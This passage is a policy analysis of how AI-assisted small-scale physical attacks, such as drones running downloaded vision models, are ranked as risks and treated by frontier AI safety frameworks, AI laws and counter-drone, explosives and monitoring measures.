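The third row rests on the deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's cases. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, and there is no comparable count for the other three threats. Past deaths are a sensible guide to priorities when the future resembles the past, but a very poor one for epidemics, which may cause no deaths for decades and then kill millions.

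Expected harm is meant to solve this by multiplying severity by probability. Suppose small-scale physical misuse kills three people a year and an AI-assisted biological attack would kill a million. The two risks are equal if the yearly chance of the biological attack is three in a million. If the chance is any higher, the biological risk is larger. Fifty years without such an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 6%, so an analyst can't determine from the historical record which risk is larger.

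Ranking by expected harm will often give the same answer as ranking by the worst case, because few people would be confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 330,000. CSIS takes this view of biology, arguing that small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences "justify sustained vigilance". However, ranking by expected harm lets anyone place a sufficiently terrible event above every ordinary risk by assigning it a tiny probability that nobody can prove wrong. This problem especially affects estimates for loss of control, since experts disagree about both the probability and the mechanism.

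Tractability, or how much of a risk extra effort would remove, can reverse the order again. Continue the example with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of the biological attack, which makes its expected toll ten deaths a year. Suppose that a certain budget would prevent 20% of the harm from physical misuse or 1% of the biological risk:

physical: 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 deaths prevented a year

biological: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 deaths prevented a year

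The money does more good against the smaller risk. If it could remove 10% of the biological risk instead, it would prevent one death a year, and reducing biological risk would again be the better use of the money. We can't decide how to spend the next million dollars from rankings of total risk, because the best use depends on how much has already been spent and what further risk reduction is left to buy.

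The cyber threat looks tractable because known precautions would stop nearly all of the recent attacks. But many organisations have ignored this advice for years, so the problem may be less tractable than it looks. With loss of control, the company running the agents can change the test, the permissions or the training, while police have no such access to a terrorist's mind. No one knows whether these changes would work on much more capable systems.

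The worst case is a reasonable basis for dividing most of the effort among these threats, because society can recover from a drone attack but might not recover from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. When choosing what to fund next, the better guide is how easily a risk can be reduced, which can justify spending on measures against small devices even if they rank last on total risk. Fishman holds roughly this position. He counts novel biological weapons and models with "something like independent agency" among the greater risks, and asks for more attention to terrorist misuse but not for it to come first.

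## How do AI safety frameworks and laws treat physical misuse?

An AI-assisted attack that kills three people falls outside the catastrophe rules of the three leading AI companies, and probably outside those of every AI law discussed here, although the companies' usage policies forbid it and criminal law punishes it. The death toll is too low, and most of the catastrophe rules cover only large general-purpose models and certain kinds of harm, mainly CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An attack with an ordinary bomb could therefore kill a hundred people and still fall outside these rules.

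A hypothetical attacker who belongs to no group asks a chatbot for help with his plan, and his device runs a small vision model that he downloaded. He kills three people, seriously injures five and does $2 million of damage. The chatbot is an example of AI as adviser, and the vision model is an example of AI as component. Almost all of the rules below apply to companies like the chatbot's developer, so they cover the vision model even less than the chatbot.

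### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which guides its decisions about releasing models, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The hypothetical attack is hundreds of times too small to meet that definition.

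OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria. Small physical attacks meet only some of them:

| Criterion | Do small physical attacks meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a path from frontier AI to severe harm | Only to smaller harm |
| Measurable: tests can follow the danger closely | Partly, since tests can grade advice but not a whole attack |
| Severe: thousands of casualties or equivalent damage | No |
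| Net new: impossible with the tools of about 2021 at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Usually not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or cannot prevent it | Yes |

The net-new criterion would exclude most of these attacks even if OpenAI lowered the required death toll to one, because people could already plan a shooting or fly a drone into a crowd in 2021. It could still cover cases where AI let an untrained person do what had previously taken a skilled team, since the outcome would arguably be new for that actor.

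OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach prompted the rewrite, as did evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capability. Neither event gives OpenAI much reason to add small physical attacks to the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework to that model.

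Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on even more severe harms. Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key domains. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

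The research threshold comes closest to covering physical devices, because Anthropic's examples of key domains include robotics and weapons development. But it concerns AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers, which is far beyond the scale of one person with one device. For now, Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of machine-learning research and misalignment. The current version, from April, added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches the critical levels. So far, Google DeepMind has set tracked levels only for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment, although they could also have been used to include smaller harms. These levels lower the threshold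 within existing categories but do not add a category for ordinary weapons. The company may add more tracked levels later.

Even if it did, another part of the framework might limit the new category's effect. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single company. But altered open models already answer most requests for help with violence, so every developer could use the same argument to do nothing.

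Other companies' policies have a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies and describes their capability thresholds as levels that would pose "severe risk".

### Usage policies

The companies leave smaller harms to their ordinary usage policies, which ban help with weapons and violence regardless of the death toll. Anthropic says it addresses concerns other than catastrophe through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI says its wider safeguards address many harms below its threshold.

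Under its framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches a high threshold in a tracked category until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A user who breaks a usage policy normally loses their account. The hypothetical attacker could be banned for his questions, but a model's tendency to answer such questions would not trigger the framework's commitments.

Usage policies also require companies to decide which users to report. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company escalates conversations with signs of serious real-world harm and notifies police when they indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that its automated system had detected an account held by the shooter and human reviewers had examined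 it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning.

That decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight, since OpenAI presumably sees many violent fantasies that lead to nothing. The company now describes its criteria for contacting police as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. With a lower threshold, OpenAI should report more attackers to police, but it will also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

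None of this affects the vision model in the hypothetical attack, because its user has no account to ban.

### California's threshold

The AI laws resemble the company frameworks partly because lawmakers built on them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. People often summarise this as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI uses nearly those words in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to try to meet Californian and EU requirements. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would exceed the statute's threshold, although the common summary would exclude it.

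The hypothetical attack kills or seriously injures eight people, which is well below the threshold. Because the casualties must come from a single incident, twenty such attacks would not meet the threshold either, even though they would kill or seriously injure 160 people in total.

The number is also not enough by itself. To count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the harm must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

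- giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bombing killed 168 people, more than three times the casualty threshold. Even if the bomber had depended on a chatbot's advice, the attack would not have met this definition, because the bomb was not a CBRN weapon and a person carried out the attack. The clause about murder might apply to a device that chose its own victims, but only if a frontier model ran it and more than 50 people died or were seriously injured.

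California's incident-reporting rules cover some smaller events, depending on the cause. A developer must report a death or injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from unauthorised access to its weights. These provisions would require a report if an agent escaped control and killed one person, but not if a man killed three people with advice from the same model.

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm, one starting at thousands of casualties and the other at about 50. Both thresholds are far above three deaths. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

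### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The hypothetical attack would not meet the threshold in either version.

The EU's AI Act has the loosest definition and sets no minimum number of deaths. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. That impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

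Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models create others. A developer could conclude that a popular chatbot's help with ordinary violence was a systemic risk if it affected enough attacks, but a single attack that killed three people would be unlikely to qualify.

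The code could matter more after the attack. Signatories must send an initial report within ten days of becoming aware of a serious incident in which their model directly or indirectly led to a death. It is debatable whether the hypothetical attack counts. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, but a chatbot that answered a question may have worked as its developer intended. The developer might also never learn that the attacker had used it.

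Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in the US Congress, none of which was law in early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator for frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description doesn't fit well when someone deliberately kills people using a chatbot's advice, because the person takes the harmful action.

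Anthropic has circulated its own bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some provisions tougher and others softer. Mowshowitz doubts that it was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. The Next Web reported in October that under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Three deaths would fall far short of that threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and illustrates the dangers with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

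These bills could still change, so their entry in the table is the least certain.

| Framework or law | Severity required | Harms covered | Hypothetical attack with three deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Outside, but usage policy applies |
| Anthropic | Existential or globally destabilising | Chemical and biological, misaligned AI, automated research | Outside, but usage policy applies |
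| Google DeepMind | Severe, or significant for some categories | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Outside, but usage policy applies |
| EU code of practice | Significant impact, no fixed number | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control, others a developer identifies | Probably outside, but may require an incident report |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | CBRN, cyberattack or violent crime by an unsupervised model, loss of control | Outside |
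| New York, RAISE Act | 100 casualties as first passed, later close to California's law | Similar to California's | Outside |
| Federal proposals | Not settled | Dangers from frontier models | Probably outside |

### Why compute thresholds miss small vision models

Most of these laws identify the models they regulate partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Regulators favor compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork.

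A small vision model is nowhere near these numbers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model needs 10 billion operations to process one image, and that training on an image takes three times as many. If the developer has a million images and goes through them 100 times:

3 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^18 operations

The developer could train about 33 million such models before their combined training compute reached California's threshold, or 3.3 million before it reached the EU's. Even a model that took 100 times as much compute would use less than 1/30,000 of the EU threshold.

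Governments have set lower compute thresholds for particular dangers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Even the lower threshold is about 33,000 times the compute used to train the vision model in the example.

A compute threshold low enough to include software that only finds people and cars in pictures would also include many student projects and harmless products. Lowering the threshold might not work anyway, because compute is not the only condition. SB 53 covers foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general output, and the EU rules require "significant generality". Software this narrow meets neither description at any level of compute.

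### Where risk catalogues put physical attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malicious use into AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. None of these categories is specifically for attacks with ordinary weapons. The chatbot's advice might fit under criminal activity, though that section mostly concerns harms such as fraud, extortion and fake sexual images. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes the small vision model.

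The hypothetical attack fits more easily into the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, because the repository also covers narrow AI. It classifies each risk by cause and domain. The attack belongs under malicious use, in a subdomain that combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. An AI-improved weapon can fit there even if it kills only a few people, although the mention of mass harm suggests that the editors had larger events in mind.

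The repository classifies cause by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. In the hypothetical attack, a human was responsible, and the harm was intentional and occurred after deployment. If the device had chosen its own victims, careful researchers might disagree about whether the human or the AI was responsible.

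Small attacks fit easily into a broad category, but grouping them this way makes them hard to study. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues used this subdomain, so it has no separate rating for drones. The safety report's narrower headings are clearer, but someone who read only the headings might conclude that AI has no bearing on shootings or bombings.

### The criticism that CBRN hides present uses

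Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have concentrated on hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected the military AI that already helps decide whom to kill. They focus on AI used for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say have facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza through the fallible use of personal information.

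They trace two popular policies, compute thresholds and limits on publishing model weights, to this concern with CBRN. They argue that both fail for targeting. None of the three systems in Gaza is a foundation model. A narrow model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one, and developers can reproduce the abilities of large models with much less compute. In their view, training data matters more, especially personal data that could help someone identify or track a target. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from commercial foundation models and keeping military AI separate from those models.

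Their point about compute is convincing and applies directly to small vision models. Their case against limiting weights is weaker. They call the debate futile because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a model whose weights are secret. But extraction takes effort and may be incomplete, while anyone can copy published weights. Their description of CBRN risks as hypothetical also predates the current generation of models.

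*Mind the Gap* is about armies and commercial suppliers, so it provides no evidence that a lone attacker could build a targeting system. But its method of starting with what people already do with AI, then checking whether the rules cover it, also applies to small-scale misuse.

### The complaint about terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism made a related complaint about pre-release testing in July 2026. It said that Western governments were pressing AI developers to submit frontier models for security review, but the reviews mainly targeted cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, with terrorism a secondary concern. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category, because general safety tests do not reflect how terrorists operate.

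The company frameworks fit this description. OpenAI's framework does refer to terrorism by non-state actors, but in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark, models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or obtaining firearms. This may be because developers train models against the most recognisable dangers and pay less attention to the weapons attackers often use, or because prompts about knives seem more innocent, since people ask about them for many ordinary reasons.

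Tech Against Terrorism has an interest here because it offers to help developers build its classification of terrorist misuse into their tests. This is only a mild reason for caution, since the organisation is a non-profit and the offer is public.

### How good is the reply?

The companies' best defence is that they exclude small attacks on purpose. OpenAI writes that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic also wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A company that put every possible stabbing through the process it uses for engineered pandemics would probably handle both badly.

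Other laws also cover the gap. Murder is a crime regardless of the software used, and explosives and aviation laws apply long before anyone dies. New duties on frontier developers would not remove a small vision model from an attacker's device, because those developers often have no connection to that model.

This reply doesn't answer Khlaaf and colleagues very well. The deaths in Gaza far exceed 50, so a severity threshold can't explain why frontier rules overlook the systems they describe. Ordinary criminal and aviation law was not designed to control how armies choose targets. The point about small models supports their argument, since they also think rules for the largest models miss the important systems.

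Khlaaf and colleagues are right about what compute thresholds miss, but their own remedy, removing personal data from foundation models, would not prevent most small-scale physical misuse either. A model can learn to find people in pictures without knowing who they are, so the remedy would not have stopped the hypothetical attacker. It could make more difference to an attacker who wanted to find one particular person.

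The reply works better against Tech Against Terrorism, but only partly. Criminal law already covers terrorists thoroughly, including their preparations in many countries, and testing a new model won't affect altered open models that people have already downloaded. But severity doesn't explain why the rules exclude an attack like Oklahoma City. The net-new criterion explains this better, because terrorists could build bombs and shoot people without AI, so a chatbot changes less than it might for a pathogen. That is a reason to put terrorism second but a poor reason to leave it untested, since a test should find out whether a chatbot changes an attacker's chances.

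The argument about small models is also irrelevant to Tech Against Terrorism's complaint, which is mainly about language models. Developers can control what their hosted language models answer. A company could address most of the complaint by testing each model for help with ordinary violence before release and fixing the problems it found. It would not have to change its definition of catastrophe or delay a release over the risk of three deaths.

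## Which measures could reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Police investigation stopped nearly all of the known plots for small-scale physical misuse in countries at peace, a better record than any other measure has. Restrictions on AI models and drones mostly affect people who obey rules or depend on a company's service. Some restrictions may still be worth having, but nobody has measured how many attacks they prevent, and researchers, hobbyists and businesses bear much of the burden.

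The entries below are rough judgements.

| Where the measure acts | Actors it affects most | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of models and code | Groups that rely on finished tools | Almost none | Slower research that is harder to check |
| Hosting | People who use company services | Some known detections | Privacy, wrongly banned users |
| Sale of drones | Careless pilots | Fair for finding pilots, poor for attackers | Hobbyists, farmers, emergency services |
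| Sale of explosives | Cells and lone attackers | Suggestive | Checks on legitimate buyers |
| Detection of plots | Cells and lone attackers | Best available, but skewed towards successes | Privacy |
| Protection of places | Anyone who attacks a protected site | Fair in wars, little elsewhere | Equipment, staff, danger to bystanders |
| Punishment | People with something to lose | None for the proposed new laws | Legal risk for researchers |

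### Publishing models and code

Righetti and Boulanin would rather change how roboticists publish than stop them. Open papers and software let other researchers check results, spare small laboratories from building everything themselves, and help engineers make reliable machines sooner. They argue that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". Engineers who build defences against drones presumably use some of the same open software.

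Their roadmap has four parts:

1. Universities teach dual-use risks within ordinary robotics courses, after training the teachers.
2. Funders, journals and professional bodies encourage researchers to assess the risks of their work, for example by making an assessment a condition of a grant or offering prizes for good ones.
3. The robotics community moderates high-risk material by screening papers before publication and checking who wants access to certain code.
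4. Roboticists agree on red lines, meaning uses of their work that they consider unacceptable.

Teaching and prizes are cheap, and a single university or conference could introduce them immediately. They would reduce the risk only indirectly, by changing what researchers choose to release.

Moderation could do more to reduce the risk but would have greater drawbacks. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv already screen biology and health papers for dangerous material, and companies that make synthetic genes commonly ask customers who they are and what they want the genes for. Righetti and Boulanin suggest sorting robotics work into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, with no screening for the lowest level and exclusion from mainstream venues for the highest. They acknowledge that laboratories, companies or governments might use such a system as an excuse to close their research. Gene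 screening is also an imperfect model for software, because a gene company makes each order itself and can check each customer, whereas a program's author has no control over copies that people get from someone else.

Some companies already set limits on how their products may be used. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other organisations signed an open letter calling for regulation on the weaponisation of general-purpose robots. If a maker's terms of use forbid violence, it can sue customers who break those terms or refuse them updates. Such terms can apply in any country, but Righetti and Boulanin doubt that they give a strong legal basis for holding people to account.

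The roadmap also recommends that the community document real cases of misuse. This would cost little and would improve risk estimates, because existing records rarely show what software a drone ran.

Righetti and Boulanin list eight options for researchers between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The last column is a judgement about how much control each option leaves after release.

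| Option | What it involves | Control after release |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Removing problematic details | Lasting, for what was removed |
| Differential privacy | Adding statistical noise to protect sensitive data | Protects the data but doesn't limit misuse |
| Staged release | Publishing parts gradually while watching for misuse | Only over parts still withheld |
| Controlled access | Admitting trusted users who accept conditions | Good while copies stay with those users |
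| Limited functionality | Publishing a weaker version | Lasting, for the withheld functions |
| Technical safeguards | Adding location limits, monitoring or protection against tampering | Varies |
| Licences and codes of conduct | Forbidding certain uses | Mainly over law-abiding users |
| Advocacy | Asking policymakers to act | None |

The cited example of staged release is OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This example combines staged release with hosted access, because OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights but deployed GPT-4 only as a hosted model.

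Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public, even if someone later discovers a danger, so the timing of a restriction matters more than its strictness. New limits on vision models that detect people or cars would achieve little, because such models have been free to download for years. General-purpose models that control robots are a better candidate for staged release, since the most capable versions are still to come and would remove more of the engineering work. Restrictions would probably hinder beginners most, because they need finished, well-documented software, and hinder armed groups with their own programmers least.

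### Monitoring by hosts

Companies that run models can monitor for misuse and close accounts. This affects actors who rely on hosted services, as Boko Haram's AI teams apparently did, according to former members Juelich interviewed. Anthropic's discovery of the weapons cell in Yemen is evidence that monitoring can find serious users, but it doesn't show how many others a company misses.

Fishman wants firms that host open models to track abuse as the leading AI laboratories do, and wants researchers to include open models in their risk evaluations. He accepts that this would not stop terrorists from running models on their own machines, but thinks it could slow their experiments. A firm that runs an open model for customers may be able to see their requests, but a firm that only distributes the files can see little more than the downloads. Monitoring downloads of vision models would reveal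 very little because such downloads are very common and usually harmless.

The privacy cost comes mainly from the rarity of attackers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

planners flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless users flagged: about 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

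Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. Human reviewers could clear most of the others, but only by reading their private conversations.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, call for safety work and regulation that better match how extremists use AI in practice. This is sensible but could make the privacy problem worse. Much of the AI use that former Boko Haram members described was mundane troubleshooting, and a detector sensitive enough to catch it would also flag many farmers and mechanics.

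### Remote identification and location limits

Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity and location in flight. The United States requires it for most registered drones, the European Union introduced it for many drones in 2024, and Japan requires it above 100 grams. Paterson and Khalil argue that if most legitimate drones identify themselves, guards can concentrate on the ones that don't.

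Drone identification is more useful for dealing with careless pilots than for stopping attackers, who have every reason not to comply. Most of the pilots the FBI encounters are merely careless, so a quick way to identify and call them would leave more time for the rest. However, a drone that broadcasts no identification may also be old, faulty or exempt, so guards who treat it as hostile will sometimes be wrong. Pilots also lose some privacy, since the American system broadcasts their location.

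Location limits, or geofencing, are software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. The Chinese company DJI, which has about 70% of the world's consumer drone market according to Paterson and Khalil, was the first to build them into its drones. On 17 November 2025, DJI (2025) announced that it would turn all its remaining no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees a warning but can still take off. It had made similar changes in Europe in early 2024 and in the United States in early 2025.

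DJI's reason for the change is that pilots are responsible for knowing and obeying the rules. DJI's *Get The Facts* adds that regulation has moved towards remote identification and "geo-awareness" (telling pilots about restrictions). Legitimate users also no longer have to ask DJI to unlock a zone, which was presumably a nuisance for surveyors and rescue teams near airports.

DJI openly removed its hard geofencing limits in Europe and the United States. Paterson and Khalil regard the decision as proof that governments can't depend on manufacturers' cooperation. They say that European, British, American and Japanese rules all mandate geofencing, but DJI's decision suggests that the European and American rules did not require a drone to refuse to fly. If governments want hard limits, they will have to write them into law.

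The loss of safety from DJI's decision is hard to estimate. Hard limits probably prevented many careless flights but few attacks, because attackers are rare. An increase in careless flights would still matter, because a hostile drone is harder to notice among harmless ones.

Paterson and Khalil propose allowing the sale of drones only if they have identification and location limits. Customs officers would treat drones without these features as contraband, and distributors who sold them would face heavy penalties. A country acting alone would struggle to enforce this against online sellers, so Paterson and Khalil want the large markets to adopt common standards. They concede that inspections would be expensive and that governments might agree only on weak rules.

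### American restrictions on foreign drones

Five weeks after DJI's announcement, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new DJI models. Most electronic devices need the FCC's approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and products on its "Covered List" can't get it. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. Paterson and Khalil describe the decision more narrowly, as adding DJI.

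The notice gives several reasons for the ban, including drone attacks, surveillance, stolen data and the need for an American drone industry. Of these, only drone attacks are about physical misuse, and the ban does little to prevent them because it regulates where a drone comes from, not what the buyer does with it. The ban makes more sense as a defence against espionage or a foreign government disabling drones remotely.

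The government soon narrowed the ban. In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones and components on a Pentagon-approved list, as well as components that count as domestic under procurement rules. *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the FCC later extended these exemptions to January 2028. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) adds that the FCC also removed toy drones from the ban, and that models approved before the ban could stay on sale.

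Two proposals from July 2026 would go further. One would end imports and marketing of already approved drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying the ones they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The other would ban imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones, including those that can fly in swarms, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). The second is more relevant to violence than the original ban, because an attacker would need to control many drones at once to cause mass casualties. Its benefit would depend on whether non-state groups would otherwise have bought such drones, and no known plot in a country at peace has involved a swarm.

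Much of the ban's burden falls on people the government wants to protect. Paterson and Khalil note that many American police forces and emergency services depend on DJI drones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warns that even a minor change to a covered drone could require new approval, which might block updates. If so, a rule meant to improve security could leave known software faults unrepaired. DJI sued in February 2026 to challenge the ban.

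### Explosives and printed parts

Most of the known plots required explosives as well as a drone. Many countries license explosives and ask sellers of certain chemicals to report suspicious purchases. Unlike drone rules, these controls also hinder attackers who switch to a car bomb or parcel bomb, so substitution cancels less of their benefit.

Cronin found that most dynamite bombings happened near explosives factories, which suggests that supply matters but doesn't prove it. The Queensland suspects allegedly had explosives, so present controls don't stop everyone. The controls mostly burden mines, farms and chemical suppliers, through paperwork and delays.

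3D-printed drone parts are harder to regulate. Australia and Britain have made it a crime to manufacture printed guns or possess their digital designs. Paterson and Khalil reject an equally sweeping ban for drones because many printed parts have ordinary uses. They propose a shared database of prohibited designs, which file-sharing sites and printer makers would use to block them. One such site, Thingiverse, already scans uploads for gun designs, after pressure from the US government.

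Gun parts are easier to filter because they usually have one purpose, while a bracket that holds a camera may look much like one that holds something dangerous. Filtering only a short list of unmistakable weapon parts would cause hobbyists little trouble, but it would also cover few dangerous parts. Paterson and Khalil provide no evidence that such filters have prevented an attack.

### Finding plots before they happen

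The authorities stopped the plot in eight of the nine cases tabulated earlier for countries at peace. This figure overstates the effect of investigation because arrests produce publicity and some of the plotters might have given up or failed anyway. Still, no other measure has a comparable record. Investigators can discover a plot through an informant, a careless message or a purchase, whether the suspect used an open model, a hosted one or no AI.

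Police are less likely to find a lone person with a grudge who tells nobody, and they can do little in territory an armed group controls. Agencies can also miss drone plots because aviation officials know about drones, intelligence services know about extremists, and local police deal with the event. Paterson and Khalil recommend a single national unit, similar to the Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401, to bring these agencies together. Such a unit should cost much less than equipping every stadium.

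CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools and increase the risks of surveillance. These effects are hard to separate because software that searches millions of messages for a plot will also process the messages of innocent people. Tips and court-approved surveillance of particular suspects affect far fewer people, and investigators can explain to a judge why they chose those suspects.

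### Stopping drones at particular places

Until recently, many police forces had no clear right to bring down a dangerous drone, but governments have begun to change this. The table mostly follows Paterson and Khalil's account from March 2026, so some unfinished reforms may have advanced since.

| Country | Main steps |
|---|---|
| United States | The Safer Skies Act of December 2025 let state and local police protect certain sites and widened the authority to take drones down |
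| United Kingdom | After drones disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018, a 2021 law gave police more powers, and the government restricted flights around sensitive sites |
| Germany | The government moved to let the armed forces stop drones over critical infrastructure, and was drafting powers for police |
| Australia | The military was buying counter-drone systems, some for domestic sites, and the government was considering equipment for police |

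Congress passed the American powers to stop drones as part of its annual defence law. They should help most at places that have local police but no federal teams. Australia is more restrictive, and its communications regulator bans jamming devices, with narrow exemptions, because jamming can interfere with other people's radio signals. Stopping a drone isn't always safe even where it is legal, because the drone may fall into a crowd and hurt the people the police meant to protect.

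Counter-drone powers can also threaten civil liberties. Police who can bring down a dangerous drone might use the same power against one that a journalist is using to film a protest. Requiring police to record and justify each use would reduce this danger at little expense.

The hardest decision is where to put the equipment. Each system covers a small area, needs constant attention and works against only some drones, so a well-protected site requires several. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 5,000 crowded sites, that protecting one costs $200,000 a year, and that one drone attack a year strikes a site at random:

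protecting all 5,000: $1 billion a year to stop one attack

protecting 50: $10 million a year to stop 0.01 attacks

Both options cost $1 billion per attack stopped, even if the equipment always works. Protecting fewer sites lowers the total cost, but it lowers the cost per attack stopped only if those sites are more likely to be attacked. If half of all attacks would have hit the 50 chosen sites, the cost falls to $20 million per attack stopped. Attackers who can adapt may then choose other sites, which would raise that figure.

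Temporary protection for major events avoids part of this problem, because the equipment can move with the crowds. The federal teams at the 2026 World Cup worked this way. They caught many intruders but no known attacker, so their record doesn't show that such teams prevent attacks.

Fishman recommends that likely targets use electronic countermeasures and subtle physical barriers. Barriers deserve particular attention because some also protect against vehicles, and they don't require anyone to identify a drone or read private messages. But they can make public places less pleasant, and no city can put them everywhere.

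### Fishman's criminal-law proposal

Fishman asks the US Congress to clarify how the law treats people who alter or use AI models for violence. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further so that it does a particular task better. Each of his three clauses would require different proof:

| Proposed rule | What prosecutors would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation | The defendant altered the model, did so for violence, and committed a crime for which premeditation matters | Purpose, since similar training has peaceful uses |
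| Doing so on behalf of a designated foreign terrorist organisation counts as material support | The work was for that organisation, and the defendant knew what it was | Separating members and helpers from admirers who act alone |
| Using a model to target people by protected characteristics can bring hate-crime charges and longer sentences | The defendant chose victims because of race, religion or another protected characteristic | Showing motive if the software also chose people by mistake |

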